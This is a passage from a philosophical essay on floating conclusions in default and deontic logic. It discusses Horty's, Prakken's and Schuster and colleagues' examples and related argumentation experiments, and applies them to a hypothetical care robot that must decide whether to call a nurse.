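Some logicians reject inheritance for this reason. Nair replies that they then have to explain the speed limit, and that the inference also follows from two assumptions that are harder to give up. The first is that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them, and the second is that logically equivalent actions are equally obligatory. "Post the letter" is equivalent to "post the letter, and post it or burn it". If the letter ought to be posted, the second assumption makes the longer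 version obligatory too, and the first then makes "post it or burn it" obligatory. Nair reports that a popular solution accepts the inference and says it sounds odd because anyone who says "post it or burn it" suggests that the listener may choose, which does not follow logically.

This may well be right about logic, but it does little to protect a machine. People who work out that they ought to post the letter or burn it still remember that they ought to post it. A robot might pass its shared obligations one at a time to a planning program that looks for the easiest way to satisfy each. Since every extension contains N, every extension also contains "call the nurse or switch off for the night", and the program would satisfy that obligation by switching the robot off, because that is easier.

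The list of actions excludes most of these weakened formulas, such as "call the nurse or switch off". But "alert somebody" could reasonably be on the list, and every extension that contains N contains it too. The robot could then comply by sending a message to a grandson who lives abroad. So the robot should prefer the most specific shared actions on its list and treat the vaguer ones as satisfied by doing those.

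The robot should also avoid storing weakened obligations as if somebody had asked for them. Suppose it derives "give the dose or sound the alarm" from "give the dose" and adds the result to its reasons. This is compatible with "do not give the dose", so van Fraassen's theory now puts the two in a single plan, which includes sounding the alarm. The explosion that the theory had blocked returns because the robot treats a derived obligation as an original one.

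Each party wants more than N. The daughter wants the robot to call the nurse so that the nurse can confirm the refusal, and the doctor wants the nurse there to override it. Separating the call from what should follow it assumes that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each, and Nair (2021), in *Deontic Logic and Ethics*, notes that some ethical theories deny this. He discusses Michael Zimmerman's example of a man whose former girlfriend invites him to her wedding. The best thing would be to accept and behave well, and the worst would be to accept and behave badly. He could behave well, but he would not. "Possibilists" say he ought to accept, because his best option begins with accepting. "Actualists" deny this, because he would behave badly if he accepted.

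The same disagreement can arise over calling the nurse. If the nurse on duty tonight would press the patient until he gave in, an actualist who shared the daughter's norms would deny that the robot ought to call the nurse. N would then no longer be a shared verdict. Whether the parties share a verdict can therefore depend on a prediction about other people as well as on the parties' norms.

### The duty left undone

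Critics of the disjunctive account say that it makes a real duty disappear. If Sartre's student joins the Free French, he will probably feel remorse for abandoning his mother, and that remorse seems appropriate. If he stays with her, it would be appropriate for him to feel remorse about the war. But remorse is appropriate only for someone who has done wrong, so he does wrong whichever he chooses. The disjunctive account instead implies that he has done everything he ought to do, because it requires only that he do one or the other. Bernard Williams and Ruth Marcus are the best-known defenders of this argument from "moral residue" or "moral remainder", the guilt and unmet obligations that remain after a conflict.

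The argument depends on how much calling an act "wrong" implies. In *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, Sayre-McCord (2013) reserves the term "genuine moral dilemma" for situations in which whatever the agent does is wrong in a strong sense, one that makes blame or guilt appropriate. He adds that the less a judgement of wrongness implies, the less it matters whether such dilemmas exist.

Opponents of dilemmas reply that the student should certainly feel bad, but that calling the feeling remorse assumes what the argument is meant to prove. Regret is also painful, and it does not require wrongdoing. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will rightly feel intense regret about the pain without thinking that she acted wrongly. Apologies and compensation don't require wrongdoing either. Someone who breaks a trivial promise in order to help a person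 in need has done the right thing, but should still make it up to the person they let down.

I find no reason in this exchange to abandon the disjunctive account for ordinary conflicts.

When two people are drowning and a rescuer can reach only one, few would say that she does wrong whichever she saves. This fits the disjunctive answer, which holds that equally strong requirements leave at most a duty to do one thing or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers find this answer less plausible in cases like Sophie's, where every option seems forbidden. Rajczi, in *When Can One Requirement Override Another?*, rejects it as a general rule, arguing that it resolves some conflicts correctly and others incorrectly.

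The reply also relies on information missing from the disjunction. The student's regret makes sense because he had a reason to stay with his mother, and "join or stay" does not record that he left her. This matters even for a robot that feels nothing. If the nurse lets the refusal stand, somebody owes the doctor an explanation, and perhaps a closer watch on the patient overnight. A robot that kept only "H or O" would count the obligation as met and have no reason to contact the doctor. It can use the disjunctive account to decide what to do, but it needs the original norms, and a record of whose they were, to determine what it still owes afterwards.

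## The case against accepting floating conclusions, and the reply

A robot that compares its extensions will derive N (it should call the nurse), but a logic can derive a conclusion that a careful reasoner would doubt. In 2002 Horty observed that researchers mostly took it for granted that a sceptic should accept floating conclusions, and seldom argued for it. He suggested what their argument might be. For the refused dose, it runs as follows:

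1. Either the extension with H (the refusal stands) or the extension with O (somebody should override it) is correct.
2. If the extension with H is correct, the robot should call the nurse.
3. If the extension with O is correct, the robot should call the nurse.
4. Therefore, the robot should call the nurse.

### The premise that one side is right

The argument is valid, and premises 2 and 3 are true because both extensions contain N. Whether it is sound therefore depends on premise 1, which is not among the robot's facts or defaults. In *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, Horty sets this argument beside an ordinary proof by cases and puts a row of question marks after the first premise.

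The conflict shows that at least one of the two defaults has failed. Both may have failed, since H and O are contraries and can both be false.

Using the logic itself to support premise 1, on the grounds that "H or O" belongs to both extensions, would be circular. "H or O" is also a floating conclusion, so anyone who relies on it here assumes that floating conclusions are acceptable, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

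The formalisms also exclude the possibility that both defaults fail. Default logic has no extension that omits both H and O. Horty finds the same assumption in circumscription, a logic that minimizes exceptions. Two conflicting defaults require at least one exception, so circumscription excludes cases with two.

Horty asks the reader to imagine that each extension has a credulous reasoner who believes it. Premise 1 then amounts to the claim that one of these reasoners is right. A sceptic, who sides with neither, has no general reason to accept that claim. Sometimes the sceptic does know that one side must be right and is only unsure which. At other times the two sides' arguments undermine each other so badly that both could well be wrong. Horty thinks such cases call for a deeper scepticism, which also withholds judgement on the floating conclusion.

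### The yacht

In Horty's main counterexample, a man's parents have half a million dollars each and are certain to die within a month. He wants to buy a yacht, which will go to someone else if he waits. He can reserve it now with a large deposit, but he can pay the balance, due in six weeks, only if he has inherited at least half a million dollars by then. If he can't pay, he loses the deposit.

The man's brother and sister have both talked with their parents about the wills. As far as he knows, neither sibling has ever been wrong or deceived anyone. His brother writes that Father is leaving his money to the brother and Mother is leaving hers to the man. His sister writes that Mother is leaving her money to the sister and Father is leaving his to the man. Both tell him he will inherit money. He can't check, because he can't see the wills, his siblings are trekking in the Andes and his parents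 are in comas.

If he normally believes what his siblings tell him, he has two extensions, one in which he inherits only from his mother and one in which he inherits only from his father. Both contain the conclusion that he will inherit half a million dollars. He should pay the deposit if he accepts this conclusion, but not otherwise.

Horty thinks the man should not accept the conclusion. Most people Horty had shown the case to were also suspicious of it, though he had not done a formal survey. Since one of the siblings must be wrong, it is easy to imagine that both are. Father may be leaving his money to the brother, and Mother hers to the sister. Each sibling would then be right about his or her own inheritance and wrong about the man's.

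Any conclusion from defaults can turn out to be false, so Horty needs to show that this one is less secure than others. He does so by changing the order of events so that the man hears first from his brother alone. The man may then reasonably believe that he will inherit, just as he would believe a bank officer who told him that the money was in his account. If the sister's letter then makes him even slightly less confident, a floating conclusion is less secure than the same conclusion supported by a single unopposed argument. A sceptic could then consistently reject the floating conclusion while accepting the one supported by the unopposed argument.

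Whether the second letter should make him less confident depends on how his siblings might have gone wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that before any letter arrives he is equally likely to inherit from both parents, only his father, only his mother, or neither. Each sibling names the correct outcome 97% of the time and makes each of the three possible mistakes 1% of the time. After the brother's letter, the chance that the man inherits nothing is 1%. If the siblings make their mistakes independently, the sister's conflicting letter makes the floating conclusion slightly safer by lowering that chance to about 0.5%, since he would inherit nothing only if both siblings were wrong.

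Suppose instead that the siblings always report correctly what their parents say, but there is a 4% chance that the parents have been telling each child a story picked at random. Either sibling's letter alone is still right 97% of the time. But the letters can disagree only if the parents have been telling stories, in which case the letters are worthless as evidence. The chance that he inherits nothing rises from 1% to 25%. Horty's verdict is right if the two sources share a cause of error, and doubtful if they don't. The example leaves this open, though a shared cause is easy to imagine when two dying parents have told their children different things.

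Horty also considers formalising the letters in a way that avoids the problem. Each letter makes two claims, one about each parent. If the man treats these as four separate reports, he gets four extensions, and in one of them he inherits nothing, so the conclusion no longer floats. Horty calls this "wishful formalization". The brother made a single joint statement, and splitting it up to get a more convenient result relies on the person formalising it to do what the logic should do.

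Another objection is that the example is persuasive because the deposit is large. If the deposit were one dollar, many people would say that the man should pay it. Horty replies that a logic would then need grades of support, rather than simply sorting statements into those that follow and those that don't. Floating conclusions would perhaps rank below conclusions that have the same argument in every extension. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a similar view from a 1994 paper, in which he accepts floating conclusions when drawing conclusions is valuable compared with the harm from mistakes, and advises against them as that harm increases. By this standard the care robot could call the nurse even on weak support, since an unnecessary call would take a few minutes of her time.

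The example has also had some influence in psychology. *Reinstatement, floating conclusions, and the credulity of Mental Model reasoning* (2004) applies it to the mental model theory of Philip Johnson-Laird and his colleagues, and places that theory somewhere between credulous and sceptical reasoning. The paper argues that if sceptical reasoning is not sceptical enough about floating conclusions, a bolder theory will also make counterintuitive predictions about them.

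### The economists

In Horty's example, economists at a conference during a period of strong growth and low inflation split into two equal groups. One group uses a model that has been reliable in the past and predicts that growth will push inflation up and cause a downturn. The other adjusts a few parameters in the same model and predicts that inflation will keep falling until it becomes deflation, a general fall in prices, which will also cause a downturn. An investor who accepts whatever both groups predict would prepare for a downturn.

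Horty thinks the investor need not do so. The upward and downward pressures on prices might cancel out, leaving inflation about where it is and the economy healthy.

This is a different weakness from the one in the yacht case. The man with the letters must doubt his informants before he can take seriously the possibility of inheriting nothing. The investor can doubt that there will be a downturn while still thinking well of both groups. Their forecasts lie on either side of an ordinary outcome, and if each group has identified a real pressure on prices, their combined evidence supports an outcome in between, which would not lead to a downturn by either route. The investor also has some reason to distrust the sources, since a model that reverses its prediction after small adjustments may not be a good guide to either outcome.

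### Prakken's hidden defaults

Prakken replied in the same year, agreeing with Horty about what to conclude in most of the examples but not about what this shows about the logic. One counterexample refutes a rule of deduction, because such a rule is supposed to hold whatever else is true. But a defeasible inference is supposed to fail when the reasoner has further information that defeats it. If readers unknowingly bring such information to an example, their reluctance to draw the conclusion shows only that the inference is defeasible, which everyone already accepted.

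Prakken thinks readers of the yacht case assume by default that people tell the truth about their own intentions. In his retelling, each sibling has spoken to both parents, and the two have heard opposite stories. This conflict is a reason not to apply the default to the parents. Once the man's premises include both the default and this exception, some extensions leave him with no inheritance, so the conclusion no longer floats.

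Small changes to the story support Prakken's warning about relying on intuitions. In Schuster and colleagues' version, the brother has talked only to the father and the sister only to the mother. Each parent presumably knows his or her own will better than the other's. If the man trusts each parent about their own money, he should expect Father's half million to go to his brother and Mother's to his sister, leaving him nothing. Knowing who talked to whom therefore gives him a positive reason to reject the floating conclusion.

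Prakken admits that some of Horty's examples contain no obvious missing information of this kind. He gives a legal version in which John says that the suspect stabbed the victim and Bob says that the suspect shot the victim. Both statements imply the floating conclusion that the suspect killed the victim. Prakken thinks a court should not accept this conclusion without more information about the witnesses, because each witness damages the other's credibility.

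His solution is to write the damage into the premises as a rule of its own:

- If a witness says something, that is a reason to believe it.
- If another witness says something incompatible with it, that is a reason not to apply the first rule.

The second rule works by undercutting, which means attacking the link between a reason and its conclusion without denying the conclusion. Horty's slides use the example of an object that looks red. A friend who says that it isn't red denies the conclusion. If the viewer instead learns that they have taken a drug that makes everything look red, the object may still be red, but its appearance is no longer a reason to think so. In the same way, Bob's and John's statements each give the court a reason to stop relying on the other. With both links undercut, no argument supports the conclusion that the suspect is the killer, so it is no longer a floating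 conclusion.

Further evidence can undercut an undercutter. Suppose Bob instead says that the suspect did not kill the victim, and a more credible witness, Al, says that the suspect did. Al's statement gives the court a reason not to count Bob's against John's, so John's testimony about the stabbing is good evidence again. A logic that rejected floating conclusions would not by itself explain how testimony loses and regains its force.

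Prakken still needs some floating conclusions to be acceptable, since otherwise a logic that never derives them would be simpler. He relies on the ice-skating case, where both defaults about Rykkje's nationality are statistical regularities. One man with a Norwegian name who was born in Holland does not show that the statistics were collected badly. Neither default undercuts the other, so the conclusion that Rykkje likes skating stands. Horty accepts this, and his slides include Prakken's example as one where "we do like the floating conclusion".

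### Whether the reply explains the difference

Schuster and colleagues object that appealing to hidden defaults mostly replaces one problem with another. Someone who rejects a floating conclusion can always say that a default was missing, but then has to explain why it seems to be missing in this case and not in a similar-looking one.

Two of Horty's examples show the difficulty. People tend to live in the city where they work and also in the city where their spouse works. Mary works in Vancouver and her husband lives in Toronto, so she probably lives in one or the other. Carol works in College Park, Maryland, and her husband works in Alexandria, Virginia. The same defaults imply that she lives in one of those two places, but Horty thinks it just as likely that the couple live in Washington, within easy reach of both jobs. Prakken adds the default that couples who work in different cities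 tend to live somewhere in between. If Mary's husband also works in Toronto, this default would imply that the couple live about halfway between Vancouver and Toronto, so it needs an exception for cities that are too far apart. Anyone who knows when to make that exception can already tell from the geography which floating conclusion to trust, so the extra default records that judgment without explaining it.

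Horty's complaint about wishful formalization also applies here. Prakken acknowledges this danger and says his strategy makes sense only if general criteria determine how to formalize an example. The rule about witnesses comes closer to this standard than the rule about couples. It does not mention the weapon or the suspect, so one can state it before hearing any evidence and apply it to other pairs of witnesses. It also explains why the murder case differs from the ice-skating case, where there are no witnesses to discredit.

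Even so, the rule is too broad. If John and Bob agreed that they had seen the suspect stab the victim, but one remembered a black knife handle and the other a brown one, their statements would again be incompatible. Under the rule, the court should again ignore both, which few people would accept. Witnesses often get such details wrong, so this disagreement is little reason to doubt that they saw the stabbing, whereas it is hard to confuse a stabbing with a shooting. Prakken can treat the handle as an exception, since his rule is defeasible, but he then needs to say how much a given disagreement damages the rest of a witness's testimony. Judging by the invented figures for the yacht, this depends on whether the same fault could have produced both reports, which has to be settled by looking at the witnesses rather than the form of the argument.

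Ignoring both sources can also be rash. Prakken adapts another of Horty's examples, in which one spy reports that the enemy has retreated to the mountains and another that it has retreated to the forest. If the reports undercut each other, the commander should not assume that the enemy has retreated at all. But suppose he also believes that the mountains are normally safe. The only argument against their safety relied on the first spy's report, which he now ignores, so he concludes that the mountains are safe. Prakken accepts this result because the reports have lost their credibility. It seems a poor basis for sending soldiers there, since the first report may still be reason not to assume that the mountains are safe, even if it doesn't establish that the enemy is there.

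These points don't restore Horty's original claim that the pattern itself is at fault. Prakken has shown that a reasoner can accept floating conclusions in general and still block many of the bad ones if the premises are detailed enough. But the reasoner still has to establish premise 1 separately in each case, and hidden defaults help only once the reasoner knows why that premise fails.

Prakken similarly suggests in closing that rules for defeasible reasoning are principles for deciding when to accept something that the premises do not prove, rather than laws of logic. Such principles can depend on the subject and on what the reasoner is trying to do, and one bad result does not refute them. Prakken expects that a judge who heard only John and Bob would ask both of them whether they had heard any sound, so the judge would not have to choose between convicting on a floating conclusion and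 discarding their evidence.

### Rival readings of a legal norm

Prakken limits his own strategy where norms are concerned. Two interpretations of a legal norm may conflict even though the defendant has committed a tort, a wrong for which the victim can sue, on either of them. Two witnesses who contradict each other give the court a reason to doubt both, but conflicting interpretations do not discredit each other in this way, so Prakken sees no reason for the judge to choose between them before finding that the defendant committed a tort.

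Schuster and colleagues take this as an admission that the strategy may not work for every example. A milder reading fits Prakken's text better, since he presents the case, along with the ice skating, as an example of a sound floating conclusion with no hidden default to look for. On either reading, his rule about witnesses does not extend to disagreements about what a norm means.

But the judge's verdict still depends on premise 1. Two conflicting interpretations of a norm can usually both be wrong, and a third that neither lawyer proposed might clear the defendant. The judge can leave the choice open only if no plausible third interpretation would change the outcome.

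Horty later moved closer to Prakken. In a passage that Schuster and colleagues quote from his *Reasons as defaults* (2012), Horty considers the possibility that floating conclusions are acceptable in general, and that cases like the yacht block them through structural features that the formal versions leave out. He and Prakken would then agree that the logic should derive floating conclusions unless something in the case prevents it. They would still need a general account of what can prevent it, which Horty lists as an open question at the end of his slides.

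## Accepting by default, with reasons to reject

Horty left open why the floating conclusion should be rejected in a case like the yacht. In answer, Schuster and colleagues propose that a sceptic should accept a floating conclusion by default and reject it only for a specific reason, and they describe two such reasons. They reached this view by collecting examples, sorting them by whether the conclusion seems acceptable, and looking for what separates the two groups.

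### Ten examples and their verdicts

Eight of the ten examples come from earlier work, much of it by Horty and Prakken. The two about a cup are new.

| Example | Conflicting claims | Shared conclusion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice skating | Rykkje is Norwegian / Dutch | He likes ice skating | Accept |
| Student housing | Susan wants to study in Amsterdam / Utrecht | She will struggle to find housing | Accept |
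| Cup, wavelength | The cup is red / yellow | Its colour has a longer wavelength than blue | Accept |
| Mary in Canada | Mary lives in Toronto / Vancouver | She lives in one of the two | Accept |
| Cup, primary colour | The cup is red / yellow | It has a primary colour | Reject |
| Carol in the US | Carol lives in College Park / Alexandria | She lives in one of the two | Reject |
| Nixon | Nixon is a hawk / a dove | He is politically extreme | Reject |
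| Economy | There will be inflation / deflation | There will be a downturn | Reject |
| Yacht | The man inherits from his mother / father | He should pay the deposit | Reject |
| Murderer | Peter used a knife / a gun | Peter killed the victim | Reject |

The same two defaults apply to Mary and Carol, but only Mary's conclusion seems safe. The two cup examples are even more alike, since in both Anna says that the cup is red and Ben says that it is yellow, and only the conclusion changes. A rule based only on how the arguments fit together would have to treat Mary like Carol and give both cup examples the same verdict.

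The evidence for these verdicts is weak. In their introduction, Schuster and colleagues refer to "clear empirical evidence" that people accept some floating conclusions and not others, but they ran no study. They asked people they knew or met, mostly academics, and do not report how many they asked or what the questions were. They admit that other groups might answer differently.

Nixon is the most disputed case. Ginsberg thought the conclusion obviously right, while Schuster and colleagues reject it because Nixon's religion and his party might balance each other out. They report that some people changed their minds after hearing this explanation. That may mean the explanation is good, but it also means those people's final answers are not independent evidence for it.

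### Five possible explanations

Schuster and colleagues test five explanations against the ten examples, starting with vagueness. Red shades into yellow through orange, so someone who hears both Anna and Ben might suspect that the cup is a borderline colour. Orange has a longer wavelength than blue, so the wavelength conclusion still holds, but orange is not a primary colour. Vagueness explains the two cup examples well, but it can't explain why the verdicts differ in the skating and yacht examples, which contain no vague terms.

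An unpublished manuscript by Broersen offers another explanation, based on direction of fit. A belief should match the world, whereas a person with a desire wants the world to match it. On this account, conflicting beliefs cancel each other out, but conflicting desires do not. For example, Susan wants to study in Amsterdam, where her boyfriend is, and in Utrecht, where her best friend is. She will have to give up one wish but will keep the other, and because housing is scarce in both cities, she will face a shortage either way.

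This explanation fails, though it would have been convenient for machine ethics because obligations, like desires, concern how the world should be. The skating example contains only beliefs, and its conclusion still seems acceptable. And if Carol wanted to live in College Park and also wanted to live in Alexandria, Schuster and colleagues would still refuse to conclude that she lives in one or the other.

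Prakken's hidden defaults can cover more of the examples. For Nixon, one could add a default that nobody can tell the military views of someone who is both a Quaker and a Republican. The cups example is harder, because a hidden default that undercut Anna's and Ben's reports would wrongly remove the wavelength conclusion along with the one about primary colours.

The fourth explanation is that a compromise between the conflicting claims may be possible. Schuster and colleagues call any serious alternative between the two a "compromise", whether or not anybody has agreed to it. For example, Carol could live in Washington, Nixon could be a moderate, prices could stay stable and the cup could be orange. But Mary has no practical place to live in between, there is no nationality between Norwegian and Dutch, and Schuster and colleagues know of no attractive student town between Amsterdam and Utrecht.

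This accounts for eight of the ten examples, but not the murder or the yacht. In the murder case, a court would doubt the witnesses rather than suspect that the truth lies somewhere between a knife and a gun.

The last explanation is therefore that some conflicts cast doubt only on the claims that clash, while others also undermine trust in the people who made them. The witnesses may have coordinated their stories or had a poor view, and the yacht buyer's parents may not want anyone to know who will get their money. Rykkje's name and birthplace come from independent sources, so the conflict between them doesn't discredit either one.

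But damage to the sources can't explain the cups example. If the disagreement discredits Anna and Ben, neither conclusion has support, and if it doesn't, their reports support both. The example of Mary and Carol raises the same problem, because the conflict between home and work takes the same form for each of them.

### The rule

Compromise and damaged credibility together cover all ten examples. Schuster and colleagues combine them in a rule: accept a floating conclusion unless

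- there is a plausible compromise between the conflicting claims, and the conclusion does not follow from it, or
- the conflict undermines the credibility of the sources.

The possibility of a compromise is the reason to reject the conclusions about Carol, Nixon and the primary colour. Damaged credibility is the reason to reject those about the murder and the yacht, and both reasons apply to the economists' forecasts. Each reason describes a way for two contrary claims to both be false. The rule also covers hidden defaults, because it describes when a default is likely to be missing.

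The rule was built to fit ten known verdicts, so it naturally fits them. Schuster and colleagues expect to find further reasons for rejection and count it as an advantage that their framework can absorb them. But this also protects the framework from counterexamples, since a third reason can be added whenever the existing two fail to exclude a floating conclusion that should be rejected. A better test would be to apply the two existing reasons to new examples and compare the results with the verdicts of people who had not heard the theory.

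The idea that the alternative lies "between" the rivals also seems too narrow. No nationality lies between Norwegian and Dutch, but Rykkje could be an American with a Norwegian surname whose parents were working in Holland when he was born. This would be as effective as a compromise in undermining the argument that he likes skating. The skating conclusion is acceptable because such cases are fairly rare, and it would be less acceptable in a town full of foreign engineers.

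The default also puts the burden of proof on whoever doubts the conclusion, so a machine that knows less about the alternatives will accept more floating conclusions. People who hear about Carol think of Washington without being asked. A program with the two defaults and no map would find no compromise and would conclude that she lives in College Park or Alexandria.

A designer also can't simply add the rule to the machine's other defaults. The rule applies only if every extension contains the conclusion, and a program can't check this until it has worked out the extensions, so the rule would have to run as a separate step afterwards. The designer could instead write each compromise into the premises as its own default, which would produce an extra extension without the conclusion, but someone would have to think of the compromises in advance. Schuster and colleagues think the right treatment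 is very hard to capture in a formal system because it depends so much on context and on what is at stake. For example, Anna and Ben have no reason to lie about a cup, so their disagreement does little to discredit them.

### Putting numbers on the two reasons

Probabilities make it easier to see what the two reasons have in common. The figures that follow are invented. Call the conflicting claims A and B and the floating conclusion C. Since A and B cannot both be true, there are three possibilities: A, B, or neither. The probability of C is then

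P(C) = P(A) × P(C given A) + P(B) × P(C given B) + P(neither) × P(C given neither)

Suppose A and B each have a probability of 0.45, and C has a probability of 0.9 if either one is true. The cases where A is true and where B is true each add 0.405 to the probability of C, so it is at least 0.81 even if C is never true when A and B are both false. If C is always true in that case, its probability is 0.91.

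A single unopposed argument would do no better, since if A had no rival and a probability of 0.9, the minimum probability of C would still be 0.81. The conflict divides the 0.9 between two claims without reducing the total. An uneven split, such as 0.8 and 0.1, gives the same minimum. Schuster and colleagues wonder in a footnote whether the economy example would change if the two forecasts were not equally strong. On this calculation, unequal strength matters only if it changes the probability that both forecasts are wrong, or if one forecast is better evidence of a downturn than the other.

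Suppose instead that the conflict discredits the sources, and the probabilities of A and B fall to 0.2 each. The minimum for C drops to 0.36. The maximum is 0.96, because there is now a 0.6 probability that neither claim is true, in which case the arguments provide no information about C. The reasoner therefore has to judge C mostly on other grounds, since discrediting the sources does not make C false.

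A compromise can do its damage in two ways, which the pairs of examples illustrate. In these four cases, C is certain if either claim is true:

| Example | P(A) + P(B) | P(C given neither) | P(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary in Canada | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Carol in the US | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Cup, wavelength | 0.60 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Cup, primary colour | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

Mary and Carol differ in how likely it is that both claims are false. The cups differ in whether the conclusion would still hold if the cup were orange. The evidence about the colour is the same for both cups, so the likelihood that both claims are false is the same too. A reasoner therefore has to ask how likely the alternatives are and what follows from them, and a favourable answer to either question can be enough to justify keeping the conclusion.

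The calculation does not determine how high a probability is high enough. Few people would hesitate to invite Rykkje skating on a probability of 0.81, but a court should not convict Peter on it. Schuster and colleagues mention stakes but do not build them into their rule. Morales Delgado (2021), in *The Source Conflict Cost Criterion*, takes a pragmatic approach to floating conclusions and includes cost in the criterion's name.

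### Experiments on a related pattern

The informal verdicts would carry more weight if experiments supported them. Several experiments have tested a pattern called floating reinstatement, which sounds like the same thing but differs in an important way. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, illustrate it with four arguments about an animal called Cody:

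- A: Cody does not fly, so Cody cannot escape by flying.
- B: Cody is a bird, so Cody flies.
- C: Cody is a rabbit, so Cody is not a bird.
- D: Cody is a cat, so Cody is not a bird.

B attacks A, and both C and D attack B. C and D also attack each other, since Cody cannot be both a rabbit and a cat. The two preferred extensions are {A, C} and {A, D}. The grounded extension is empty because every argument has an attacker. Someone who follows preferred semantics would therefore accept A again, or "reinstate" it, after seeing C and D, while someone who follows grounded semantics would not.

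Here, unlike with a floating conclusion, both extensions contain the same argument, A, and only its defence differs. Even a sceptic who rejects all floating conclusions would therefore accept A. An experiment on whether people accept A can count against grounded semantics, but it can't show whether they side with Ginsberg or Horty.

The Cody example contains a floating conclusion, that Cody is not a bird. The conclusions of C and D are identical and their premises conflict, although Rahwan and colleagues describe the conclusions as contradictory. The participants rated only the conclusion of A. Still, anyone who became more confident in A after reading C and D probably did so because they now doubted that Cody was a bird, whichever animal Cody was.

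Rahwan and colleagues first tested simple reinstatement, in which only one argument defends A, on 20 people in offices, shopping malls and other public places in Dubai. On a seven-point scale, average confidence in A's conclusion was 5.9 when A stood alone, 4.0 after B appeared and 5.2 after C. A second study randomly assigned 47 people to simple or floating reinstatement, using new sets of arguments. Confidence again fell and partly recovered, with no significant difference between the two groups, though with only about two dozen people in each, the study could have missed a modest one. In the floating group, participants who thought C and D equally good regained about as much confidence as those who preferred one of them, so they do not seem to have just picked a side.

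Participants may also not have seen the intended pattern. Cramer and Guillaume (2018), in *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, showed these arguments to 27 students and 14 specialists in pilot studies. Rahwan and colleagues intended some attacks to run in only one direction, so that B attacks A but A does not attack B. Only 17% of the students and 44% of the specialists read them that way, and most participants thought the attacks ran in both directions.

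Cramer and Guillaume then chose arguments that people had mostly read as intended and tested 130 students at the University of Luxembourg, 60 of them on floating reinstatement. Each student marked every argument as accepted, rejected or undecided, discussed the answers in a group, and then gave a final individual answer. The arguments concerned scientific publications, a calculation tool or news reports, with 20 students for each topic. The results for A and B, the two arguments on which the theories disagree, were:

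| Topic | Answers that preferred semantics predicts | Answers that grounded semantics predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific publications | 100% | 0% |
| Calculation tool | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| News reports | 67.5% | 27.5% |

The result for news reports may have been weaker because argument A claimed that Donald Trump had shot a lion. Some students may have found this implausible, or trusted news less than science.

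The scientific example resembles the murder case more closely than the Cody example does, because its sources contradict each other. An old encyclopaedia states that amylase is an enzyme, and a 2006 article denies it. Laboratories at Harvard and Oxford then both correct the article, but the Harvard laboratory concludes that amylase is a biologically active enzyme and the Oxford laboratory that it is a biologically inactive one. The two laboratories thus share the conclusion that amylase is an enzyme, despite their conflict. All 20 students accepted the encyclopaedia's argument and rejected the 2006 article's, so they evidently did not think that the disagreement had discredited both laboratories. But they may have relied on the encyclopaedia once they had rejected the article, so the result only indirectly supports accepting floating conclusions.

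People were more cautious in a later, harder experiment, which Cramer and Guillaume (2019) describe in *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*. They asked 61 students to look for treasure on an imaginary island where the islanders accused one another of being untrustworthy. The study used 12 patterns with a total of 60 arguments, and each student saw half the patterns. Grounded semantics now predicted 75.0% of answers and preferred semantics 68.4%. The best predictor, at 75.5%, was CF2, a theory that divides the arguments into groups linked by circular attacks and evaluates them group by group. Its lead over grounded semantics was not statistically significant.

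Grounded semantics leaves 48 of the 60 arguments undecided, so a student could match it almost perfectly by choosing "undecided" whenever there was some reason for doubt. Cramer and Guillaume excluded 12 students whose answers were often incoherent, and found that 22 of the remaining 49 answered in line with grounded semantics. They suggest that the more complex task led more people to take this shortcut. The task also encouraged doubt about sources, since every attack was an accusation against an islander. The researchers used practice examples to teach students that two islanders who accused each other should both be marked undecided. The islanders in the published examples also name different hiding places, so they share no conclusion that a student could accept.

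None of these experiments tests the verdicts on the ten examples. A suitable experiment would show Mary's case to some people and Carol's to others, do the same with the two cups, and ask directly about the shared conclusion. It could also vary how serious a mistake would be. The results would help show whether Schuster and colleagues have found a pattern in ordinary judgement, as they set out to do.

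Evidence that people reason a certain way would not settle whether a machine should reason that way. Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen, in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, report three online experiments on simple reinstatement, each with about 100 complete responses. They confirmed that an attacked argument does not fully recover when another argument defends it. But they warn against treating such findings as a standard of good reasoning, because people also make systematic mistakes about probability, and those mistakes are no reason to change probability theory.

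### The stolen jewellery

In another example from Schuster and colleagues, the answer depends on the law rather than intuition. Police stop a car and find jewellery from a recent robbery. They have reason to believe that the driver stole it, but he claims that he bought it. Theft and buying stolen goods are crimes in both Germany and the Netherlands, so he seems punishable either way. According to Schuster and colleagues, a German court can convict him of whichever crime carries the lesser penalty, but a Dutch court can't convict him unless the evidence clearly shows which crime he committed.

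Their only source for this contrast is a 2007 personal communication from Hans Nijboer. They cite no statute or court decision from either country, so it is safer to treat the example as an illustration of two possible rules than as a description of German and Dutch law.

In their story, it is also clear that the driver committed one of the two crimes. If so, the court has the premise that Horty said a sceptic usually lacks, and it can conclude by ordinary proof by cases that the driver is punishable. A real court would first have to rule out a third possibility, such as that he bought the jewellery with no reason to suspect it was stolen.

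A judge under the Dutch rule could therefore be certain that the driver had committed a crime and still be unable to convict him, because the court must establish which crime it is punishing. This is true even though no compromise is available, and even if the sources are reliable. Institutions can require agreement on the grounds for a decision as well as on its result. Where they do, a shared conclusion is not enough to act on, however well supported it is.

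### Suspending judgement

Someone who rejects a floating conclusion should suspend judgement rather than believe its opposite. A court that distrusts both witnesses to the murder, for example, has no new reason to think that Peter is innocent. Schuster's later doctoral dissertation, *Suspension of Judgment in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), examines how artificial systems could suspend judgement, covering both those that reason with logic and those that learn from data. She finds that some can already communicate neutrality, while others cannot respond constructively to uncertain or conflicting information, and she proposes changes that would let them suspend judgement. In her profile on the philosophers' directory PhilPeople, she explains that systems designed to give definite answers may give arbitrary ones if they cannot suspend judgement.

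In default logic, one of the dissertation's listed subjects, a sentence can be missing from a sceptic's conclusions without the sceptic having suspended judgement on it. "Nixon is a pacifist" is missing because the extensions conflict over it, while "Nixon liked marmalade" is missing because none of the premises bears on it. Only in the first case has the reasoner weighed the arguments and suspended judgement.

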